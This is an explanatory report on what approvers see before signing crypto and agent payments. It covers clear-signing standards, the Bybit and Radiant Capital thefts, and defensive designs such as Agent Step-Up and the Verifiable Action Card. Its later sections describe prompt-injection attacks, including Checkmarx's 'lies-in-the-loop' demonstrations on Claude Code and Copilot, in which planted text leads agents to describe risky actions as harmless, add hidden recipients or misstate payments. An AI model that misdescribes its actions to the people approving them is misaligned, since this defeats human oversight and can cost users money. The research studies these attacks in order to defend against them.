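*EIP 712*, by Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans, proposed the standard that most wallets now use. The application supplies the message as separate fields, a schema that gives each field's name and type, and a "domain" that identifies the application and the network. The signature covers all of this, so the USDC contract will reject a permit if a dishonest website has renamed the "spender" field to something more reassuring.

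Ethernauta's *EIP-712* lists the fields of a USDC permit as the owner, the spender, the value, a sequence number and a deadline. If the firm signed one for the supplier, the bookkeeper might see a value of 25000000000 and a deadline of 1798761600, which is midnight UTC at the start of 2027. She could read every label and still misjudge both numbers. *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, calls the standard a step forward but not enough. Qin and Duan add that wallets tend to display the fields in a programmer's format that overwhelms ordinary users.

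The deadline is also misleading because it limits how long the spender may wait before submitting the permit, while the allowance it creates may last much longer. Ekubo's wallet shows the two periods separately, because a permanent allowance could otherwise appear to expire within the hour. It also warns that whoever holds the permit can use it, and that the use won't appear in the wallet's activity. For these reasons, the wallet always sends permits to the owner for review, even when standing rules let an agent's ordinary transactions through.

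### Who writes the plain sentence

Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024), several of them from Ledger, proposed *ERC-7730* to supply information that the interface and EIP-712 leave out. It defines a description file that a wallet reads alongside the transaction. The file lists the contracts and networks it applies to, and the wallet must check these first. For each function, the file gives a short phrase such as "Send" and a format for each input.

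Sourcify illustrates this with the file for Tether, another dollar token with six decimals. The file marks one input of "transfer" as an amount of the token whose contract the transaction calls, and the other as an address that the wallet may replace with a trusted name. The wallet uses these markings to display "Send", "Amount 1 USDT" and the recipient's name. With the same kind of file for USDC, it would display the supplier's payment as "Send", "Amount 25,000 USDC" and the supplier's address.

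The standard's creators expect application developers to write most of the files, since developers know what their contracts do, but anyone can contribute one. Bruikman (2026) announced in *Clear Signing* on May 12 that the Ethereum Foundation would look after a shared registry, which Ledger had started. She notes that the files accompany transactions and are not embedded in them. The approver's signature therefore doesn't cover the description. If the file is wrong, the approver reads a false description, but the signature on the real transaction is still valid.

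The approver therefore depends on someone having checked the file. Sourcify makes clear that being in the registry doesn't mean a description is safe. Auditors and wallet makers can sign statements, called attestations, that a file accurately describes its contract, and each wallet's maker decides whose attestations to accept. The auditing firm Cyfrin published the first ones. A wallet might use only files that both Ledger and Cyfrin have approved.

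Bartosz Rozwarski and Alex Forshtat, who both helped write the standard, disagreed about what should happen when reviewers withdraw their approval of a file. In the forum thread *EIP-7730*, Rozwarski argued that a wallet would find no valid attestation and refuse to clear-sign, and that this was enough. Forshtat wanted a separate status for files that reviewers had removed as malicious. His concern seems justified, because without that status an approver would see the same screen for a known fraud as for an honest contract that nobody has described yet.

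Even a correct file takes token symbols and names from other records, which can be false. According to Ethereum Improvement Proposals, wallets should show the full address next to any name and indicate where the name came from, and they must warn the user when they can't verify this information.

### Coverage in 2026, and what appears without a description

Bankless' *Ethereum's Fix for Blind Signing* reports that more than 40 protocols (services built from smart contracts) had published descriptions at the launch in May 2026. They included Uniswap, an exchange, and Safe, which provides multisignature wallets. Sourcify has the source code of over 28 million contracts on more than 180 blockchains. Comparing these two counts overstates the gap, because one protocol can use many contracts and people rarely use most of the 28 million. A better measure would be the share of transactions that have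 a description.

Ledger, Trezor and Ambire had working support for the format in their wallets, and imToken planned to add it. Sourcify thinks the format could handle "maybe 99%" of cases. The format's designers deliberately didn't make it a full programming language, so that small devices could run it safely. It is still changing. The first major version is already obsolete, and a wallet must reject a file written for a major version it doesn't support.

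When no usable description exists, what the approver sees depends on the kind of transaction. According to Ledger's *The Evolution of Clear Signing*, the company's devices have always shown simple token transfers in readable form, so the bookkeeper should be able to read the 25,000 USDC payment on one. For an EIP-712 message without a matching description, Ledger says its device falls back to blind signing. When one instruction contains another, the standard allows a wallet to show only a hash of the inner one if it can't find a description. The approver may then see a readable description of the outer instruction but not know what the more important inner one does.

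A description in the registry may also fail to reach the device. Ledger says that a transaction from another company's wallet appears in readable form only if that company has an agreement with Ledger. On Ledger's touchscreen devices, a separate check scans for suspicious patterns and warns users before they sign.

### Simulation

Unlike a description, a simulation shows a transaction's effects. The wallet or a company's server runs the proposed transaction on a copy of the blockchain's current state, without sending it, and reports what changed. For the supplier's payment, it would show the firm's balance falling by 25,000 USDC and the balance at the supplier's address rising by the same amount. This works even for a contract that nobody has described, because the simulation runs the contract's code.

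The forecast holds only if conditions stay the same. A USDC transfer is fairly predictable. If the firm's balance fell too low in the meantime, or Circle froze one of the addresses, the transfer would fail and the firm would lose only the network fee. Trades are less predictable because prices move. imToken gives the example of a screen showing "Swap 1,000 USDC for at least 0.42 WETH" (WETH is a token equivalent to ether). A simulation might forecast 0.43 WETH, but the contract enforces only the 0.42 minimum, so the approver should decide whether she would accept 0.42.

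Ghosh calls such changes "state drift". A preview can also be wrong if the server that supplies its data has an out-of-date copy of the blockchain, or if an attacker controls that server.

Simulation is least useful for lasting permissions. A simulated "approve" shows no loss because the money leaves later, and a permit isn't a transaction, so the wallet can't simulate it directly. Ekubo advises owners to treat simulation results, token names and agents' explanations as "context rather than authority". If the preview and the decoded fields differ, the approver should rely on the fields, because the signature covers them.

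### The same questions for a bank transfer and a card purchase

If the bookkeeper paid the supplier by bank transfer, she would find most of the answers on the form. She would see an account number, an amount in dollars and a date, and wouldn't need to look up decimals or decode a function. A single transfer doesn't give the supplier permission to take more money later, though a direct debit would.

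Bank payments differ most from Ethereum transactions in how the payee is identified. Banks identify their customers when they open accounts, and many in Britain and the euro area compare the payee's name with the name on the account before the customer confirms. Ethereum has no equivalent of either check. Banks also assign account numbers themselves, so a fraudster can't try billions of them to find one that resembles the supplier's. He can still open an account for a company with a similar name, or persuade the bookkeeper that the supplier has changed banks.

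An approver of a card purchase sees the merchant's name and the amount, but usually not the account that will receive the money. The name may belong to a payment processor or parent company she has never heard of. It is harder than with a bank transfer to tell whether she is also allowing future charges, because a merchant that stores the card can charge it again and the terms may be on another page. That permission may last until she cancels it, sometimes past the card's expiry date, because banks can give merchants the new card details. However, she can dispute a charge if the goods never arrive, so a mistake is less likely to be final.

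Neither method can show whether the firm ordered the goods. The bookkeeper needs the purchase order and someone who saw the delivery to confirm that. The table lists what she can confirm about the 25,000 USDC payment and its variants.

| Question | In the transaction or message | In an outside record | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is paid? | The full address | A saved address that the supplier has confirmed | Whether the supplier really controls it |
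| How much? | 25,000,000,000 units | Six decimals, from a trusted token list | Whether the firm owes that much |
| In what asset? | The token contract's address and the network | The contract address that Circle publishes | Whether the token will keep its value |
| By which function? | The first eight characters of the data | The contract's code, or a description that reviewers have checked | Whether to trust the code and the reviewers |
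| With what lasting permission? | None in a transfer; the spender and limit in an "approve" or a permit | Earlier allowances, on the blockchain | Whether the spender needs the permission |
| Until when? | No date in a transfer; a deadline in a permit | Pending transactions, and how long the token's allowances last | Whether the period is reasonable |
| With what effect? | The instruction only | A simulation under present conditions | Whether conditions will hold and the data source is honest |
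| Is the invoice real? | Nothing | The purchase order, the delivery note, a call to the supplier | Whether those records and people are reliable |
| Was the purchase wise? | Nothing | Other suppliers' prices, the firm's budget | Whether the goods are worth the money |

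## Published cases in which the approval screen misstated the transaction

An approver who checks the payee, the amount and the function still relies on the screen to show the transaction she is about to authorize. Sometimes it shows a different one, and what she can do then depends largely on who controls the text on the screen. Attackers controlled the wallet's website in the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit, and the approvers' own computers in the 2024 theft from the lending service Radiant Capital. In demonstrations by researchers, a web page or an AI agent supplied the false description.

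### Bybit and the wallet's website

On February 21, 2025, Bybit planned to move ether from a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline, to a wallet it used for day-to-day business. The cold wallet ran on Safe's multisignature software and required three signatures for a transfer. The first signer enters the transaction on Safe's website and signs it. Safe's server stores the transaction, and the website shows it to the other signers. After the last signature, anyone can send the transaction to the network.

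The Star's *A US$1.5bil hack* (2025), a reprint from the New York Times, recounts that Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last person to sign, logged on one night to approve what looked like a routine transfer. Thirty minutes later, his chief financial officer called to tell him about the theft.

According to the security firm CertiK, Zhou said in a livestream two hours after the attack that all the signers saw the correct address and transaction data on Safe's website. The site's web address was also genuine, so the usual advice about fake websites wouldn't have helped. The data changed on its way to the Ledger hardware wallet he used to sign.

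The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) quotes the interim report of Sygnia, the security firm Bybit hired to investigate. Sygnia traced the altered transaction to code in the cloud storage behind Safe's website. It found the code on every computer that Bybit's signers had used for the transaction, but no break-in at Bybit itself. The code acted only on transactions from Bybit's wallet and one other address, which probably belonged to the attackers. Other customers' transactions went through normally, so they had no reason to raise the alarm. The attackers replaced the altered files with clean ones two minutes after the malicious transaction went through.

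### What the signers saw and what they signed

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) compares the intended transaction with the one that reached the network. The third column of the table draws on the paper's reconstruction, which used a common browser wallet and a Trezor hardware wallet instead of the signers' own devices.

| Field | Safe's website | A device that lists the fields | What the signatures covered |
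|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Bybit's other wallet | An unfamiliar address | A contract the attackers had created three days earlier |
| Ether sent | The planned amount | 0 | None |
| Instruction | A plain transfer | A long string of characters | A function named "transfer" that changed the wallet's code |
| Type of operation | An ordinary payment | The digit 1 instead of 0 | Permission for another contract's code to act as the wallet |

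A Safe wallet is a smart contract, and it keeps a record of which program it runs. Normally it sends instructions to other contracts, which can change only their own records. The operation type that Bybit's signers unknowingly authorized let the attackers' contract change the wallet's records. The contract then replaced the wallet's program with one the attackers had written.

The transaction the three people signed therefore moved no money. The attackers emptied the wallet afterwards in separate transactions that needed no further signatures from Bybit, taking about 401,000 ether and several other tokens. CertiK values the loss at about $1.46 billion, and Rivas and colleagues put it at more than $1.4 billion. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time.

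Decoding the instruction might not have exposed the fraud. CertiK notes that the instruction looked like a simple token transfer rather than a change to the wallet's code, which would have been more alarming. Programmers can give a function any name, and the attackers had named theirs "transfer".

The operation type was a weak warning, although Rivas and colleagues consider it the most important difference between the two transactions. Bybit had deliberately signed a similar transaction of the same type on January 14 to move another token. The recipient and amount were better warnings. A transfer of ether to Bybit's other wallet should have shown that wallet's address and an amount above zero, and neither check requires decoding anything.

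Those checks were possible only on a device that listed the fields. Rivas and colleagues point out that a hardware wallet without support for EIP-712, the standard for signed messages with named fields, would have required blind signing. According to the research firm Four Pillars, Zhou later said that his device displayed "a lot of code" and no clear destination address. CertiK reports that he also said he hadn't checked the transaction data on his Ledger before signing.

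The published accounts give these two statements different weight. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, which helped trace the money, says in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that the signers approved without verifying the full details on the device. Four Pillars blames the limits of hardware wallets, which it says made checking impractical. Both explanations are probably right. People who regularly see unreadable text on a device have little reason to study it, and at least one of the signers did not study it that day.

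Safe's server may also have held evidence of the fraud. Rivas and colleagues infer from the altered code that the server stored the harmless transaction alongside signatures on the malicious one. A program that compared them would have found a mismatch. Safe seems to have added this check after the theft, and the researchers confirmed that its server now rejects mismatched signatures. The check makes the same attack harder, but attackers who control the website can still change what it displays.

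The signers could have made a similar comparison themselves by computing the hash of the intended transfer with separate software and checking it against the hash on the device. They could also have simulated the data the device received. A simulation would have shown no ether leaving the wallet, even though the transaction was meant to move a large amount.

Bybit had software that looked for suspicious withdrawals by analyzing patterns in transactions and user behavior, but checking Safe's website for altered code was probably outside its scope, according to Communications of the ACM. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that compares each transaction with preset rules. A rule that the cold wallet may send ether only to Bybit's own addresses would have rejected this transaction. The service would have to run before the last person signs, because the wallet accepts a transaction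 from anyone who holds enough valid signatures, and the attackers submitted this one themselves.

### Bybit's and Safe's accounts of responsibility

In a February 27 statement, Bybit (2025) blamed a breach at Safe. It said the attackers had obtained a Safe developer's credentials, entered Safe's systems and used that access to "totally deceive signers". Bybit stressed that two outside firms, Sygnia and Verichains, had found no sign of a break-in on its side. Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025), published in June, again attributed the theft to an outside service and maintained that the exchange had followed industry best practice.

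According to the June statement, security experts would supervise the whole authorization procedure from then on. This sensible change suggests that Bybit saw weaknesses in how its own people had approved transactions. heise online's *Biggest theft in history* reports that Zhou told the New York Times he regretted that Bybit hadn't left Safe for a better system.

In a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) on February 28, Safe's team agreed that the attack had come through a developer's computer, and added that outside researchers had found no vulnerabilities in Safe's smart contracts or in the source code of its website. This is compatible with Sygnia's findings, because the attackers altered the copy of the code that the website delivered and did not need a flaw in the original. Secure source code could not protect the signers, because their browsers ran the altered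 copy.

Changpeng Zhao, former chief executive of the rival exchange Binance, called Safe's public explanation vague. The Block reports that he also asked how the attackers had got past several signers' Ledger checks, and whether the signers had been unable to read the transaction or had failed to verify it.

In March, Safe published further findings from its investigation with the security company Mandiant and described transaction checking as one of the industry's biggest security problems and "not just a user and education problem", according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). Safe had an obvious interest in sharing the blame with others, but the technical evidence partly supports its claim. Rivas and colleagues found that EIP-712 could not make the inner instruction readable even on a device that supported the standard.

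According to heise online, Charles Guillemet of Ledger told the New York Times that such a failure was unacceptable in 2025. Ledger also had an interest, since it made the device that Zhou used.

The theft required failures at both companies. Safe's website displayed a false transaction, and Bybit's procedure let signers approve transactions without a readable version from another source. Rivas and colleagues also fault the choice of wallet. Bybit mainly needed to transfer ether and tokens, which a simpler contract could have done without letting outside code run with the wallet's authority.

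Most of the money is still missing. Bybit (2026) announced in August that it had recovered about $48.4 million, roughly 3% of the loss, and that exchanges and other companies had frozen about $30.5 million more. Bybit has sued North Korea and the Lazarus Group, the hacking group that US authorities hold responsible.

### Radiant Capital and the approvers' own computers

Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending service, lost about $50 million in October 2024, four months before the Bybit theft. The security firm Halborn puts the loss at $53 million. Radiant also used a Safe multisignature wallet, which required signatures from three of eleven people. Halborn observes that this gave the attackers eleven potential targets.

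Radiant published a post-mortem two days after the theft. SecurityWeek reports that attackers had infected three developers' computers with malware. The developers thought they were making a routine change to emissions, the rate at which Radiant issues reward tokens. Safe's interface displayed the legitimate transactions while the developers' devices signed fraudulent ones.

Radiant's post-mortem, as reported by The Record, said the three developers used hardware wallets and worked in different places, which made a coordinated physical attack less likely. The distance did not protect them from an attack over the internet.

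The one visible sign that something had gone wrong was an error reported by the wallet. AMLCrypto's *Developer Device Hack at Radiant Capital* explains that this error led the developers to try signing again. The repeated attempts let the attackers collect the signatures they needed. An error message has many innocent causes, and someone who has just checked a transaction is unlikely to check it again with the same care. It would have been safer to stop after an unexplained error, read the fields on the hardware wallet and repeat the check on a different computer.

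In a later update, quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Radiant Capital Shares Update After Sophisticated Cyberattack Leading to $50M in Losses*, Radiant said its developers had simulated the transactions with a service called Tenderly and verified the transaction data, and that these checks showed "no obvious discrepancies".

The developers most likely tested the harmless transaction displayed on their computers, while their hardware wallets received a different one. A simulation can't reveal a substitution if it uses the data from the false screen. To detect it, the developers would have needed to simulate the data that reached the signing device, or compare that data with the transaction they had tested.

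Some of the people who lost money had not approved anything that day. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers also took funds from users' accounts through allowances the users had granted earlier. Control of Radiant's contracts apparently let the attackers exploit these permissions.

At both Radiant and Bybit, three people read a legitimate transaction on a Safe screen and signed something else, but the causes differed. Coinlive reports that Safe reviewed the Radiant theft and found that its own website had worked normally, while the attackers had altered the data on compromised devices during signing.

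This difference affects which precautions would have helped. If one of Radiant's developers had opened the wallet on a clean computer, that developer's hardware wallet would have received the real transaction instead of the substitute. At Bybit, a clean computer would have loaded the same altered code from Safe's website, so the signers needed software from another source. In both cases, reading the fields on a separate signing device could have exposed the substitution, if the device had displayed them clearly.

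An approver may not be able to tell which kind of attack she is facing, and experts have also mistaken one kind for another. On the day of the Bybit theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that attackers had compromised several signers' devices, as they had at Radiant. Sygnia later found evidence that the attack came through Safe's website instead. The Trail of Bits article also grouped both thefts with the $230 million theft from the exchange WazirX in July 2024.

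After the Radiant theft, Safe sensibly advised customers to use signing devices from different manufacturers and to connect them through interfaces they trusted. The attackers who robbed Bybit did so through Safe's own website, which was presumably one of the interfaces its customers trusted.

### Approval prompts written by an agent

An attacker may be able to falsify an AI agent's approval screen just by planting text where the agent will read it, whereas the thieves who robbed Bybit and Radiant first had to break into someone's computer.

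In September 2025, the security company Checkmarx published an attack it called "lies-in-the-loop". Security Boulevard's *Checkmarx Surfaces Lies-in-the-Middle Attack to Compromise AI Tools* (2025) describes a demonstration on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Planted text led the assistant to present a risky action to its user as safe and reasonable, and the researchers could then get it to run a command of their choice.

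The assistant paused and asked the user for approval, as designed, but the attacker had influenced the description the user had to rely on. In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) traces this weakness to the agent writing the summary that the person approves, and calls the missing property "consent integrity".

Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* describes further demonstrations that Checkmarx published in December. In Claude Code, the researchers tampered with the contents of the approval prompt. In Microsoft's Copilot Chat, another assistant for programmers, planted elements could mislead the user because the software handled text formatting incorrectly. The planted text can enter the agent's context long before the prompt appears, so a user may have no reason to connect the request with a document the agent read an hour earlier.

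The demonstrations used prompt injection to defeat human approval, which OWASP, an organization that publishes security guidance, recommends as a defense against prompt injection. They don't show how often such attacks succeed in ordinary use. They involved commands on a programmer's computer, not payments, but a payment agent that describes its own requests has the same weakness.

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent reads a fraudulent invoice that contains planted instructions. It prepares a transfer to a stranger and sends her a message: "Pay the paper supplier's $4,200 invoice, due Friday." She recognizes the supplier and the amount, so the message seems right, but it leaves out the account number, which is wrong.

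*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several ways text can mislead an approver. It can surround the dangerous part of a request with harmless material or push that part out of view. The approver can see a sign of this, because the prompt is unusually long or the exact action isn't on the screen. She should find the exact command or payment fields before deciding, and refuse if the software doesn't show them.

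A false summary may contain no such sign. It can be short, clear and consistent with what the approver expects, so the approver can detect it only by comparing it with the proposal. The bookkeeper could open the draft payment in her accounting software and compare the account number with the firm's saved record for the supplier. This check works only if the software takes the number from the payment itself, because a note written by the agent would repeat the false description.

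### Labels supplied by a web page

An approval screen can also be wrong when the agent accurately repeats what it has read. Irshad and colleagues study agents that operate a web browser for the user. These agents identify buttons partly by their labels, and whoever made the page chose the labels.

In one published test case, the user asks the agent to save a transfer as a draft, but the page's "Save draft" button actually sends $5,000 to a stranger. A simple approval screen copies the label and presents the action as saving a draft. The user approves it because that is what she asked for, and the money leaves her account. The agent has followed her instruction and repeated the label accurately.

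Another test page offers to make a $20 payment but submits a much larger one to an attacker's account. A third has an ordinary-looking contact form that secretly sends a copy of the user's message to an outside address. The researchers ran all of these on their own computers, without real money or accounts.

The user could not have found the discrepancy by reading the page before approval, because the page didn't display the values it was about to send. The recipient and the amount were in the form, but only software could easily read them. Comparing them with the user's instruction would have exposed all three cases. She had asked for a draft rather than a transfer and for $20 rather than a larger sum, and she had never mentioned the outside address.

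AP2's sample approval card has the same weakness, since it displays a name that the merchant chooses.

### Why an untrusted description undermines the approval

Irshad and colleagues use these cases to make a general argument. They write θ(a) for the true details of an action *a*, such as the recipient and the amount, and σ for the description that the approver reads. In many current systems,

σ = f(ℓ, m)

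where ℓ is a label from the web page and m is text from the language model. The true details don't appear on the right-hand side. The approver accepts if σ seems consistent with her intent, *I*. An attacker therefore succeeds by making θ(a) harmful while keeping σ harmless.

In the "Save draft" example, the transaction θ(a) is a $5,000 transfer to a stranger, but its description σ is a request to save a draft. The approver learns nothing about θ(a) by reading σ. If an attacker can produce the same description for a good transaction and a bad one, she can't tell from the description which one she is approving.

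The researchers conclude that the language model should be treated as untrusted during approval. Even a model that works as intended reads pages written by strangers, and its summary may repeat their words. A company that builds its approval screen from such summaries therefore lets those strangers influence the evidence shown to the approver. The description should instead depend on θ(a) and *I*, and it should appear where an attacker can't alter it. The researchers designed their Verifiable Action Card for this purpose.

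An attacker who can influence a description can't always control it. Language models sometimes ignore planted instructions, and Irshad and colleagues found that some models resisted the more obvious ones, so an attacker who needs the model to write a convincing lie may fail. An attacker who uses a false label largely avoids this problem, because the model only has to repeat the label.

An approval based on an untrusted description can still stop some attacks. If a user asked for a summary of an article and the attacker left the word "delete" on the button, she may refuse. The argument is that her approval provides no assurance against an attacker who chooses the words carefully. Anyone deciding how much money to entrust to an approval step has to plan for such an attacker.

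The researchers' measurements are consistent with the argument but add little independent support. Attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no approval step and 72% of the time with an approval screen based on the page's label. The approver was a program that the researchers had designed to accept harmless-looking labels, so the small difference shows only that few of the test attacks had labels that gave them away. It can't show how often a person would have noticed something wrong.

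Irshad and colleagues also assume a less capable attacker than those behind the thefts, one who can't change the browser's own code or take over the user's computer. At Radiant, the attackers had taken over the computers, and at Bybit, they controlled the code that was supposed to describe the transaction from its true details. Reading those details directly is a good defense against misleading labels and summaries, but it fails if an attacker controls the software that reads them.

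## Producing the approval screen from the transaction itself

After reading the fraudulent invoice, the bookkeeper's agent described the payment in a message that left out the account number. With trusted rendering, ordinary code that the agent can't change builds the approval screen from the fields of the proposal, so the account number appears however the agent would have described the payment. AP2 requires the same of its trusted surface.

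### From the proposal to the screen

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues published Agent Step-Up (ASU), a gateway that enforces spending limits and also produces approval screens.

The gateway must first intercept the proposal. An agent that uses ASU has no bank password or payment key, so it can only send a request to the gateway, which holds the credentials. The agent may attach an explanation of what the payment is for.

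Next, the gateway rewrites the request in a standard form that lists the tool the agent wants to use, the kind of action (pay, send, delete and so on), every value the agent supplied, every recipient, and an expiry time. The gateway writes email addresses in lower case and file locations in full, so that the same action always produces the same text. Each tool has a fixed list of fields, and the gateway rejects any request that contains a field not on the list. Otherwise an agent could add a field that changes the payment but does not appear on the screen.

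The gateway then builds the screen from the standard form and sends it straight to the user's phone. The agent gets back only a reference number, so it can't edit the text on the way. The agent's explanation, which isn't part of the standard form, appears in a separate box that stays closed until the user opens it, with a warning that the agent wrote the text and that it may be false.

With invented details, the bookkeeper's screen for the fraudulent invoice might look like this:

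| On the screen | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Pay 4,200.00 USD | The proposal's amount and currency |
| To account 5520 8817 3046 | The proposal's account field |
| Warning: first payment to this account | The gateway's record of earlier payments |
| Reference: "Invoice 1182" | Text the agent filled in |
| Unverified explanation: "Pay the paper supplier's invoice" | The agent |

The screen shows the approver the account number and the fact that the firm has never paid that account, which is odd for a regular supplier. The agent's message included neither fact. The screen can't establish who owns the account. The gateway processes a request like this in about 3.5 milliseconds, so letting the agent write the screen instead would save almost no time.

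### Rules for displaying the fields

Trusted code can still produce a misleading screen because the agent supplies the values that the code displays. Kodathala and colleagues based ASU's display rules on attacks they had tried on approval screens.

In one of these attacks, a user asks the agent to email a report to a boss, and the agent adds a blind copy to an outside address. The agent's summary correctly names the report and the boss but leaves out the blind copy. ASU's screen puts both addresses in the title and adds a line that counts them. It does the same for every recipient, account, web address and file location in a request. If the screen picked out one "main" recipient, the agent could hide a second.

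The screen also has to show types and units. ASU puts text in quotation marks and gives the type of each value, because software may treat the word "true" differently from the yes-or-no value true. For money, the unit matters more than the type, since 25,000 could mean dollars, yen or millionths of a USDC. *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*, a tutorial on Ethereum's website, includes a sample currency exchange screen that shows the token beside each amount.

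Some characters take up space but print nothing, others reverse the order of the text around them, and some letters from other alphabets look the same as Latin ones. ASU replaces characters outside a permitted list with visible codes and flags them. It also shortens long values, with a button to expand them, and replaces a long run of blanks with a marker showing its length. In one test, the agent tried to push a harmful command out of view behind blank characters. The screen showed the number of blanks and warned about the command.

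Agents can sometimes choose field names as well as field contents. If a field that the agent named "Verified" appeared among the trusted labels, an approver could mistake it for the result of a check by the gateway. ASU therefore lists agent-chosen names in a separate section, each with the same fixed prefix.

The last rule is that two different transactions must never produce the same screen. Kodathala and colleagues found a failure of this kind in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. One of its features shows the user a form with text written by the tool's operator. In their test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical forms, and both payments went through when the user's software accepted them. Under MCP's specification, developers are already supposed to use a different method for sensitive requests.

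ASU has an automated test that checks for matching screens. But screens that satisfy the rule can still mislead people, because two long account numbers that differ in one middle digit produce different screens that look almost alike. ASU also prints the transaction hash, though few people would compare hashes by eye. The first-payment warning protects better here because the gateway compares every digit.

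Developers mostly have to apply these rules themselves. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten toolkits and programs for running agents and found that those with structured fields left developers to build a screen from them. Only OpenClaw came with a screen that revealed invisible characters and limited text length. The researchers read OpenClaw's code but did not run it.

### The Verifiable Action Card

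A payment tool gives the gateway a neat set of fields. An agent that operates a web browser may give it only a click on a button, and the code has to work out what the click will do. Irshad and colleagues published a design for this in September 2026, the Verifiable Action Card. It has five parts:

1. The browser labels everything the agent reads as coming either from the user or from the web page. The label warns the language model not to take instructions from the page, but the design doesn't depend on the model obeying.
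2. Before a click that might be irreversible, trusted code inspects the button and the form around it. It reads the destination site, the recipient, the amount and any file to upload, and ignores what the button's label claims.
3. The browser shows these details on a card in its own interface, outside the page, where the page can't cover or restyle them. The most prominent button is "Deny".
4. A set of fixed rules decides whether an action needs approval and how risky it is. The risk is "elevated" if the user's instruction doesn't mention the outside recipient or the amount, or if the user only asked the agent to read something. Other actions need a single tap.
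5. When the browser sends the form, it checks the recipient and amount again and cancels the action if either has changed since approval.

In the "Save draft" case, the card shows a transfer of 5,000 to a stranger's address, labels these details as coming from the page, and marks the action as elevated risk.

The researchers tested the card on 24 web pages they had built, 13 with attacks and 11 with legitimate tasks. They used five language models and ran a smaller test on GPT-4.1. Without an approval step, attacks succeeded between 68% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, though the 100% comes from a model with only seven usable trials. With the card, no attack succeeded on any model. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 80% without an approval step, and the approver blocked none of them.

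The approver was a program that refused whenever the card showed elevated risk, so it did not need to read the recipient or the amount. The browser could have got the same result by refusing every flagged action automatically. The test therefore measures the risk rules and the final recheck, and gives little evidence about the display. A person might ignore the warning, or notice a wrong recipient that the rules had missed. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that only a study with people could measure how often approvers catch an attack.

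The risk rules would also be less reliable in an office than in the test. They search for the recipient and the amount in the user's instruction, and in the legitimate test tasks the user had either supplied those details or wasn't sending anything to an outsider. The bookkeeper's instruction, "pay the invoice", contains neither an account number nor a sum. The card would flag the payment as elevated risk even if the invoice was genuine, and she would soon get used to approving flagged payments. The rules would work better if they compared the recipient's account with a saved list of suppliers' accounts.

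The published routine for reading a form also stores only one recipient, and each new match replaces the previous one. If a form had two recipients, the approver would therefore see only the last one matched, which breaks ASU's first display rule.

### When the agent lies about the transaction

Kodathala and colleagues tested ASU on the same 609 pairs of a user task and a planted instruction they had used to test its spending rules. The pairs come from AgentDojo, a public collection of tests for agents that handle email, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace chat. The agent requested the harmful action while claiming to carry out the user's task. The approvers were again programs. One compared everything on the screen with the user's task, and another treated the agent's text as true whenever the screen showed any. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

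| What the screen showed | Approver that compared the screen with the task | Approver that believed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| An agent-written summary | 54% | 54% |
| The proposal's fields and the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
| The proposal's fields only | 3% | 5% |

For the careful program, building the screen from the proposal removed nearly all the successful attacks. The 3% that still succeeded never reached an approver. On the banking tasks, the attack success rate fell from 67% to zero. The estimates are less precise than 609 tests would suggest, because the tests reuse 26 planted instructions. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rate are 42% to 65% with the agent-written summary and 0% to 11% with the screen built from the proposal.

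The careful program did better than any person would, because it had the correct screen for each task to compare with and never missed a difference. Kodathala and colleagues call its results an upper bound. They also ran a smaller set of scripted attacks against a program that overlooked differences at rates they chose. When the agent lied about an email, that program let the attack through every time with an agent-written summary and 10% of the time with the trusted screen.

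The trusted screen did not help the program that relied on the agent's explanation, because the screen showed that false explanation alongside the correct recipient. Attacks fell to 5% only when the researchers removed the explanation. This program is also an extreme case, and people presumably fall somewhere between the two extremes.

The researchers found the same dependence when they analyzed the design with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols. They proved that ASU executes only what the approver accepted, assuming the approver decides from the trusted fields. Without this assumption, Tamarin found an attack in which the agent writes "send 5 to alice" while the transaction pays 500 to the attacker. The approver accepts, and the phone validly signs the payment of 500.

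Designers therefore have to decide whether to show the explanation at all. For a routine invoice, the bookkeeper loses little if the screen omits it, because she already knows why the firm is paying. But the agent may be the only source of the reason for an unusual payment. Without that reason, she may refuse a legitimate request or ask the agent in the chat window, where its answer appears with no warning label. Kodathala and colleagues recommend keeping any explanation in the closed box. That seems a reasonable compromise for unusual payments, though they haven't tested whether people who open the box then ignore the fields.

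In these tests, a trusted screen on the agent's own computer did as well as one on a phone, but none of the tests included an attack on the computer's display.

### Showing too little and showing too much

Kodathala and colleagues found that more attacks succeeded when the approval screen showed only the payee and the amount. A designer might choose such a screen because people believe short messages and skip long ones. The test used an agent that described its actions honestly, and the approver was the program that overlooks some differences. The short screen let through 20% of attacks and the full screen 6%, because the short screen omitted details such as the subject and text of an email or an additional recipient.

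For a plain bank transfer, the approver mostly needs to see the payee and the amount. For a cryptocurrency transaction, the screen also has to show which function the transaction calls, or a payment could look the same as an "approve" call.

The opposite risk is that a fuller screen is harder to read. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* by asking 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions proposed by an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens and made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful proposals.

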